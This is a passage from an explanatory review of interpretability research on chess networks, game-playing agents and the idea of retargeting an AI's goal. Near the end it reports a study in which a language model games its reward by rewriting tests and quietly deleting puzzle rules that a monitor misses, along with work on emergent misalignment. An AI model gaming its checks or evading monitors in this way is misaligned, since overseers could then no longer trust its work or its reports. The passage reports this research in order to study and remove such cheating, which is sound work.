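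A single variable in such a network can represent several squares. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that many of Chess-GPT's features respond to a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. A rule that uses this feature can be counted as depending on one variable or on two squares.

### Future moves in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. It normally searches through possible continuations, but its neural network can also choose moves without search, and plays this way at an Elo rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent against them.

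Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch the activations for one square without patching the others. From 900,000 puzzles, the team kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it could not. For each puzzle, they made a second position with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network.

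They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the move's probability. Three squares had large effects. In the early layers it was the square that differed between the two positions, and in the last layers the square where the best move lands. In between, it was the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Patching that future square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Those averaged 0.55, which would take 50 per cent to 37.

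One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of a future move to the square of the immediate move. When Jenner and colleagues removed the single attention weight connecting those squares, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the player's following move with 92 per cent accuracy.

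Patching misses whatever the two positions share, so it doesn't show that Leela uses only three squares and ignores the other 61. Suppose a bishop on c4 guards the mating square in both positions. Patching c4 then copies much the same information about the bishop and changes little, even though the mate would fail without the bishop.

The results also depend on the kind of puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Leela therefore seems to have some momentary sparsity, because different components matter in different positions. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the player's fourth, though probes read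 those much less accurately.

Leela can also find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed each layer's activations into the part of the network that picks a move. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted towards safe play, and 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Someone who had traced only the look-ahead would therefore have predicted the wrong move.

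### A pawn that changed the move

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split both the neurons and the attention of another Leela network into sparse features. For each of the network's top two moves in a position, they picked the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. The two sets overlapped by 7.05 per cent on average, compared with 0.17 per cent for random features. When the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap was only 1.63 per cent. Two moves in the same position can therefore depend on largely different features, but these figures don't measure how many features a move needs, because the number was fixed at 100.

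One example from Lin and colleagues is directly relevant to sparse dependence. White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and a slightly higher one to a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn in place but ablating the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues think the network overestimated White's need to defend.

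The network's choice of move depended on the pawn, even though the best move did not. Similarly, some people kept track of obstacles that made no difference to the falling ball. Lin and colleagues selected this one chess example, so it doesn't show how often irrelevant pieces change Leela's choice of move.

The components a chess network relies on can change even when the board and the weights stay the same. Maia-3 is a network that imitates human players and takes their ratings as an input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the average depth of the heads that mattered for forks increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece. It also increased for quiet moves and blunders. A map of the network's chess circuit made at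 one rating may therefore be wrong at another.

### How well general models play

General language models are much weaker at chess than these specialised networks. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a small engine that plays like an amateur. The table shows results, in per cent, for some of these models on 1,000 single positions, without a list of legal moves to choose from. A move counts as good if Stockfish ranks it among the best three.

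| Player | Legal, board shown | Good, board shown | Legal, game record only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 62.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 40.5 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 23.7 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 72.7 |
| Maia-1100 | 100 | 78.3 | – |
| Random legal moves | 100 | 14.8 | – |

Even with 98 per cent of its moves legal, o3 would get through forty moves without an illegal one only 45 per cent of the time if mistakes were independent. The last column also shows that some models lose track of the board when they have to reconstruct it from the moves.

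*LLM CHESS* (2025) similarly found that, among the models it rated, only o3 was stronger than the average chess.com player, who is rated 611. But measured strength depends heavily on the form of the question. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 could play when given games in standard notation, which would resemble the game records in its training text, but closer analysis suggested that it relied on memorised patterns. All these results are for models released by the end of 2025, so they may understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

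### Chess training and general training

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on chess. They began with supervised fine-tuning on chess discussions and filtered games, then used reinforcement learning with Stockfish as the judge. The model's share of legal moves rose from 9.8 to 66.3 per cent after fine-tuning and to 87.6 per cent after reinforcement learning.

Some of the model's other abilities improved too. Its score on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, rose from 25.9 to 48. It also did better on a maths competition, and reinforcement learning that included chess problems helped on one programming test. But Liu and colleagues warn that the supervised chess training may lower scores on two other programming tests.

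Chess and logic puzzles may share only a way of working through a problem, so the model's improvement on the puzzles doesn't mean that solving them uses knowledge of chess. After the chess training, the model wrote out more steps and checked its answers more often, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. Models that had supervised chess training followed by reinforcement learning on maths or code, with no more chess, also improved on ZebraLogic. A skill can share a way of working with many others without using any of their facts.

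Whether general training helps a model learn chess is less clear. Strong play doesn't require it, since Leela has had none. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models predict the move that a human player made. GPT-3.5, listed at 175 billion parameters, predicted 53.7 per cent of moves correctly, and the smallest version of Maia-3, with 5 million parameters, predicted 55.4 per cent. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a model with 25 million parameters, trained only on chess puzzles, that solved beginners' puzzles better than recent open language models with chess training.

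On the other hand, a general model's earlier training may limit what it can learn later. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that language models trained on chess by reinforcement learning stopped improving well below expert level. It suggests that their earlier training included too little chess, and that reinforcement learning can't supply the missing knowledge. If so, that is an argument for including more chess in the original training, not more material on unrelated subjects. Researchers could test whether unrelated knowledge helps by training two copies of one network on the same chess data, one starting from random parameters and the other from general training. None of these studies makes that comparison.

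Nobody seems to have located chess ability in the neurons, features or circuits of a general language model. Nobody tries to remove it in these studies either, though research on unlearning, which aims to make models lose chosen knowledge, may include an attempt. The central claim of the grandmaster example is therefore untested in the kind of system it describes.

### An experiment on a general model

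Researchers could test it with existing methods, but they would need a general model with public weights that plays competent chess, which might mean 99 per cent legal moves and an even score against Maia-1100. Of the language models in the table, only o3 comes close, and its weights aren't public. A newer open model might qualify. Researchers could also fine-tune a weaker open model on chess, but the fine-tuning might itself separate chess from the model's other skills.

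The next step is to split the model's activations into sparse features and choose the ones unrelated to chess. The researchers should choose features that matter for some other subject, such as Portuguese verbs, tax law or the price of coffee, without looking at how they behave during chess. If they chose features because they were inactive during chess, the model's chess ability would be guaranteed to survive, since setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. They should also leave out features that matter for all these subjects, because those probably have general functions such as tracking grammar.

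They would then ablate growing sets of these features, perhaps 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent of the total, removing each set all at once so that duplicates can't hide each other. At every step they would measure:

- the share of legal moves;
- the quality of the moves, as the average fall in Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning;
- performance on the subjects whose features they removed;
- performance on a simple writing task of the same length as the chess answers.

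The last measure guards against the problem seen with the twelve neurons, whose removal ruined maths by disrupting all long answers. Unusual positions would be best, because a model can play familiar openings from memory. With 10,000 positions, a fall in the share of legal moves from 99 to 98.5 per cent would be clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers should also repeat the test with at least two kinds of ablation, since the values an ablation inserts can do damage of their own.

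Each set should be compared with several random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers and about equally active on ordinary text. Suppose the model has 50,000 features and chess relies on 1,000 of them. A random set of 5,000 would include about 100 of the chess features, while a set unrelated to chess would include none. If removing either set does not harm the model's chess, the model may have plenty of spare capacity, and the result is weak evidence about which features chess uses.

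| Chess after the ablation | The other subjects | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged, but much worse after random ablation | Collapse | Supports sparse dependence |
| As bad as after random ablation, while simple writing survives | Collapse | Counts against it |
| Worse, along with simple writing | Collapse | General damage, so no conclusion about chess |
| Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | The ablation failed to remove the knowledge |

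The size of the largest set of features that can be removed without harming chess play also matters. If a model could lose half its features and still play the tested positions within the chosen tolerance, it would need at most the other half to do so. However, the features never reproduce a model's activations perfectly, and the missing part could contain knowledge that the ablation doesn't remove. A result of 50 per cent would also be much weaker than the grandmaster example suggests.

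So far the opponent has been silent, so nothing outside the board has mattered. The researchers should therefore repeat the games with an opponent who talks. In some games the remarks would be idle, such as comments on the weather. In others they would reveal a mood that affects how often the opponent misses a trap, as in Ruthenis's example of chess during an argument. The opponent could be a program, so that its mood really did affect its mistakes and the researchers knew by how much. The model should see the current board at every turn, because it might otherwise lose track of the pieces in a long conversation.

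If the useful remarks raised the model's win rate from 55 to 60.5 per cent, the researchers would need nearly 1,300 games of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could then ablate the model's features for emotions. If the gain disappeared but play against a silent opponent stayed the same, that would mean the model can use its knowledge of people when playing chess but normally doesn't.

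The model might instead correctly predict, when asked, that an angry opponent will miss the trap, but still never set one. Its chess would then look encapsulated in Fodor's sense. If idle remarks about the weather changed its moves, its chess would depend on something irrelevant to the game, as Leela's choice depended on the g2 pawn.

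## Isolating or retargeting a system's goal

A chess grandmaster playing a child may want to lose while making the game look close. She uses the same knowledge of openings and tactics as in a tournament, and only her goal is different. Some alignment researchers hope to change a trained AI in the same way, by finding the goal in its network and replacing it.

### Just retarget the search

John Wentworth proposed retargeting an AI's goal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which the AI has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. He also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search, a process that can take any goal and look for a plan to reach it. Researchers with good enough tools for reading networks would find the concept and the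 search, then connect them by rewiring the search or setting its input.

Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment, choosing a goal that would be good for the AI to pursue, from inner alignment, getting the AI to pursue that goal rather than another one it picked up in training. Wentworth claims that retargeting would completely remove the inner problem, because engineers would set the goal directly. Retargeting would leave the outer problem unsolved. He also doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He expects that engineers would have to repeat the procedure during training to keep a half-formed search from doing harm with the wrong goal.

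Wentworth argues that if either assumption fails, rival schemes probably suffer too, and that an AI without a general-purpose search may not be very dangerous anyway. The second point is less certain, because a system could be extremely capable in the domains it was trained on without being able to plan for arbitrary goals.

In Ruthenis's planning loop, retargeting would mean replacing the test c, which serves as the goal, and leaving the world model and the simulation as they are. This is easy in the formula, where c is a separate symbol. In a real network, it would take four things:

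1. The goal depends on few variables.
2. Researchers can identify those variables in the network.
3. The variables reach the planner through a connection that researchers can change separately.
4. The system stays competent after they replace the goal.

Sparse dependence supports only the first of these. Even then, it applies only to recognising success, not to planning, because an agent may need many more variables to reach a distant goal than to recognise it.

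For example, a visitor to a town with 1,000 junctions wants to get to the station, and she can use a map to find a route. If she decides to go to the library instead, she changes one variable, her destination. Her friend has no map, only a list of which way to turn at each junction to reach the station. The friend's goal is just as simple, but the list has no entry for a destination. To reach the library, the friend would have to rewrite the turn at every junction where the way to the library differs from the way to the station. As long as both are going to the station, an observer couldn't tell from their routes which of them has the map.

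Identifying the variables may also be hard. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) accepts that an AI may have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but argues that these could be very fuzzy. Wentworth thinks engineers may have to write the target in the AI's own conceptual language, because no ready-made concept will fit. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". Engineers could overwrite the old goal without understanding it, provided they knew where the search takes its input.

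### One format or many

Ruthenis gives a reason to expect that such an input exists. A customer ordering a sculpture from an artist needs an agreed way to describe sculptures, or the same order could produce a horse one day and a bishop the next. If there are very many possible sculptures, the customer and artist will describe them by their parts, such as the number of figures and the expression on each face. Ruthenis expects the specialised parts of a network to develop shared formats in the same way. Researchers who decoded one format could read every message written in it. They could also edit those messages with few side effects, because the channel exists only to carry them.

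On this view, the planner has to draw on the whole world model, so it reads the model in one consistent format. Each heuristic reads only the few variables it needs, in whatever format it happened to learn. Redirecting a thousand heuristics could therefore mean decoding a thousand formats, whereas redirecting the planner would mean decoding only one.

Ruthenis offers this as an expectation and reports no measurements. A reader suggested that the heuristics might be more uniform, because if two parts of a network already exchange information, it would probably be easier for a third part to learn their format than for them to learn a new one. If Ruthenis is right, however, changing the planner's goal would only partly retarget a system that also relies on heuristics, since the heuristics would still serve the old goal.

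### Heuristics built around one goal

In the replies to Wentworth, one reader objected that search may be a small part of what makes a system competent. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might examine ten, or a million, so its competence depends mostly on how it chooses which plans to examine. If training fitted that choice to the old goal, judging plans by a new goal would only change which one the system picks from the same list. For example, a planner that generates ten routes to the station, when asked for a route to the library, would return whichever of the ten passes closest to the library.

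Another reader used the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Suppose someone wants it to finish the game with as many pawns as possible. (The reader's version was to maximise the number of pawns a player ever has, but each player starts with eight, which is already the maximum.) The engine could still use the rules of chess, but its methods for judging whether a move helps to win would no longer apply, and someone would have to compute a new table of solved endgames.

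Wentworth replied that a planner can produce heuristics for new goals. In a maze, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a rough guide to any destination. He expects trained systems to have general methods like this one, as well as heuristics about their environment that are useful for many goals. He also pointed out that people take on new goals all the time. Within a couple of years, one acquaintance had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and write moderation policies for a website. Wentworth admits that most people act mostly from habit and don't use this ability much.

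The first reader accepted that a network could have such a design but expected search to play a minor role in practice. The second reader worried that a retargeted AI might plan so much less efficiently that it could not compete with AIs that kept their original goals. How much competence a network would lose when given a new goal depends on how it combines planning with habit, and researchers have studied this in three small game-playing agents.

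### An agent that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

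To test whether the agent chose at random, the researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths split. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. It therefore seems to have had at least two goals, and the situation helped determine which one it pursued.

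The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, but also something else.

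Mini and colleagues then chose a place in the maze and set just one of the 32,768 activations, the one corresponding to that place, to a high value. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from its usual route to the top-right corner. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average probability of a correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At those rates, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong or wasted move 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have also tracked it in ways the researchers hadn't found.

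Some edits worked in only one direction. The researchers recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and called this difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent when added but had no effect when subtracted.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", but they are retargetable only in a limited sense. The edit gave the agent a false belief about where the cheese was, and the agent went on looking for cheese. The edit can send the agent to many parts of the maze, but can't give it a goal that isn't a place, such as staying away from walls.

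### A planner with its goal built in

The maze agent may not plan at all. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, provides a clearer case of planning. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without any built-in planning procedure. The network has 1.28 million parameters, according to their talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. It often moves in circles before it touches a box, and it solves more levels when given extra time to compute before the first move.

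The network stores its plan in channels that, like those of the maze agent, are maps of the board. Each of the simplest ones stands for a direction. A high activation on some square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed to the right. The network builds a path in several steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
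3. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it.
4. If a box has two possible paths, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels holding the plan had stored from earlier moments, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 41.3 per cent when they did the same to 37 of those channels chosen at random, and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the 37 channels that don't hold the plan. They also edited the channels for the agent's and the boxes' movements, which made the agent take a different action of their choice 88.1 per cent of the time.

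Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Wentworth's proposal assumes this kind of system, but this network doesn't have its goal in one place. The aim of getting boxes onto targets comes from the weights that detect targets and start paths there. The preference for short routes comes from how paths grow. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but the activations along a path don't record its length. Paths grow only a few squares at a time, so a short one usually connects first and then suppresses the longer one. To remove the preference for short routes, engineers would have to change the weights that extend paths, which the network also uses to plan.

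Knowing about those weights still let the researchers improve the network's competence, though this didn't change its aim. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. Someone could perhaps give it a new aim by making it detect targets where there are none, but this would be the satnav trick again. The network has no obvious input for a goal such as lining the boxes up along a wall. Sokoban never requires this, so nothing in training would have led the network to develop such an input.

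### Twelve new goals for one agent

An agent that has to do many different things might have more use for a planner that accepts any goal. *Searching for Goals* (2025) describes an attempt to test Wentworth's idea directly on such an agent. The agent had about 5 million parameters and had trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and try to survive. They earn rewards for a long list of achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

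The researcher first looked for a goal in the agent's activations, using linear probes to predict the next achievement it would complete, item it would gather, item it would make and square it would interact with. The probes did well, but so did probes given only the game's raw observations. If the agent is standing next to a tree and has no wood, it's usually clear from the screen what it will do next. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations also did not make it pursue other goals. These results don't rule out a stored goal, because the probes could find only goals that the researcher had thought of, and only if the network represented them linearly.

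The other approach borrowed grafting from research on language models. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps each, with a heavy penalty on changes to the weights. Each copy had one of twelve new rewards:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons;
- making torches or arrows;
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood;
- placing stone on water or on lava.

The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the agent to match the fine-tuned copy's score on the new reward. Small grafts chosen this way had performed badly in RoBERTa. The penalty on changes may explain why they worked here.

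Two further tests examined whether the changed weights were specific to particular goals. One compared the 25,000 most-changed weights from different runs. Five runs with the same reward shared a notable fraction of these weights, whereas five random sets would almost certainly share none. But random sets may be the wrong comparison, since Zhu and colleagues found more overlap than chance even between reinforcement-learning runs with different data. Comparing runs with different rewards gives better evidence. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, which requires much the same exploring and fighting.

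In the second test, the researcher grafted the weights for two rewards at once, averaging any weights that appeared in both sets. The agent mostly pursued both goals and kept much of the improvement from each. This would be surprising if both grafts had written to a single slot for the current goal, because averaging two goals there would probably produce neither of them.

The researcher concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes tied to particular goals, but no long-range planning that could serve an arbitrary goal. Training it to gather coal may only have strengthened the habits that already led it to coal. Ten of the twelve rewards were for things the agent had already been rewarded for in ordinary play, and placing stone on water or lava was already useful for getting around. The grafts therefore show that few changes are needed to promote a goal the agent had practised,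 but not how to give it a new one. The researcher suggests that an agent built on a language model might have less trouble with new goals, because it may have learned about almost any goal from text.

The scores also measure only the new reward. An agent that gathers coal must still be able to stay alive and find its way around, but a full test of its competence would also check the skills it no longer needs.

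Each of the three agents falls short of what Wentworth's plan needs in a different way. In the maze agent, researchers found a variable they could edit, but it represents the cheese's location rather than the goal of reaching it. The Sokoban network plans, but part of its goal is in the planning machinery itself. The Craftax agent can take on different goals, but no one has found a general planner in it. All three are tiny by current standards, and the Sokoban and maze agents were each trained for a single task, so a general AI could be quite different.

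### When a narrow change spreads

Language models are closer to the general case, but experiments on them have found a new difficulty. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reviews the research on it. Betley and colleagues first showed the effect by training models to write insecure code. Turner and colleagues then produced it with training data about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and showed that it can also arise from fine-tuning with LoRA.

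Training these models to write insecure code affected many other behaviours, so they evidently learned something that those behaviours also depend on. If their coding had depended only on a few variables specific to coding, the training should have affected little else. These wide effects fit with sparse dependence, which limits how many variables a behaviour depends on but not how many behaviours depend on the same variable. In the toy model that judged film reviews, reversing the single parameter w reversed the verdict on every review. A goal may likewise depend on very few variables and still affect everything a system does.

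Later findings support this reading. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions associated with misalignment in the activations of separately fine-tuned models, and they could use what they found in one model to suppress the bad behaviour in another. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a direction in the residual stream that influences whether a model refuses a request. Some broad dispositions may therefore depend on one or a few directions. This might make them easier to change, but it might also make it harder to change only one thing, such as what a model aims for when it writes code.

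A shared direction also doesn't show that these models use the same machinery. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examines whether the same attention heads are responsible for the misalignment in different fine-tuned models. Finding the same heads in each would not be enough, because Li and Subramani found that circuits of large components overlap heavily even for quite different tasks. Researchers also have to check that the shared heads have similar effects. Suppressing bad behaviour doesn't show that a model's goal has changed either, since the suppression can come from general damage, as when losing twelve neurons ruined one model's maths. A test of retargeting would have to show that the model now competently pursues something else.

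### Training a part that can be removed

Researchers who can't find a separable part in a finished network can try to create one during training. Ordinarily, every training example can adjust every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose which parameters each example adjusts by masking the gradients. Text about biology, for example, can be made to change only the parameters set aside for biology, so zeroing those parameters after training should remove the knowledge. Cloud and colleagues found that this can work even when they route only a limited part of the relevant data.

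Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that treats three kinds of text differently. Text that a classifier confidently labels as biology updates only the removable parameters. While the model trains on text that is clearly about something else, the removable parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text that the classifier can't label confidently updates all the parameters. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia this way and then set the removable parameters to zero. This did little harm to the model's other abilities, as it needed about 6 per cent more computing power to reach a given level of general knowledge.

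They also measured how much biology text it took to return the model's biology predictions to their usual level. They compared this with two models that had never seen the articles in question, and with one that had learned biology normally and then gone through unlearning.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
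| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Removable parameters | 92 million tokens |

The unlearned model recovered about seven times as fast as the one with removable parameters, which suggests that most of its biology knowledge was still there. Knowledge that a network learns in the usual way seems hard to remove. A goal learned that way might be just as hard to remove, though none of these tests involved a goal.

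Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to the neurons in each layer:

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Here h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. In an 800-million-parameter model, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could give a virologist a version with only the virology module on. The usual alternative is to train a separate model for each group of users on text filtered for that group, so five versions cost five times as much as one.

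Roland and colleagues used a compute ratio to measure what a module holds. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on it as well as an ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. In an experiment with children's stories, they made four topics removable. The core kept a ratio of 0.94 on the remaining topics, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered stories. Topics whose modules were on averaged 0.95. The topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" still had a ratio of 0.61 with its module off.

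A model that had never seen a story about deadlines reached 0.65, because stories about deadlines share their grammar and much of their vocabulary with other stories. So most of what a model needs to predict them is general, and a removable module can hold only the rest. The share specific to a skill seems to grow with model size. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models got larger, while general abilities held up. Roland and colleagues think that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, while larger ones also learn facts found only in text on the subject.

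Labels matter too, because nobody can sort a whole training set perfectly. When only half the text had labels, the removed subjects had a ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering treats unlabelled text as ordinary text, so the model still learns the unwanted subject from it. With routing, once a module has begun to specialise in virology, most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text seems to go into that module too. But Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible for any method if an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

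In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating a goal by routing a tendency to cheat, rather than knowledge of a subject such as virology. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve number puzzles by writing code. The model had to return both its solution and the test that would check it, so it could earn full reward by rewriting the test. An automatic monitor recognised only one of the three ways to do this, which was to replace the test with one that always passes.

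Taking away reward whenever the monitor caught the model stopped it from replacing the test, but in about 26 per cent of its attempts the model deleted the rule that each number may be used only once, a change the monitor couldn't detect. Ward and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and gave the model two new sets of neurons, one of them removable. When the monitor caught the model cheating, only the removable set learned from that attempt. Both sets learned from all other attempts. The model also practised ordinary programming problems with the removable set switched off.

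Before the researchers deleted the removable set of neurons, the model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of its attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles honestly than it had before this training. The drop in cheating depended on the routing, since the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time after the deletion when both sets of neurons had learned from every attempt. The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common, presumably because the model got no extra reward for avoiding the monitor.

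These three methods also address a weakness of ordinary ablation, which puts a network into a state that never occurred in training. They train the network with removable parts switched off, so it learns to work without them. Wentworth's proposal has no such step, and a planner trained on only one goal would have to pursue a new one without any training on it.

But removing a tendency is easier than replacing a goal. Ward and colleagues needed a monitor that could recognise at least some of the cheating, and they still had to teach the model what to do instead. Because they froze all of the model's original parameters, the routing could isolate only what the model learned during the new training. Any goal it already had would have stayed in the frozen parameters.
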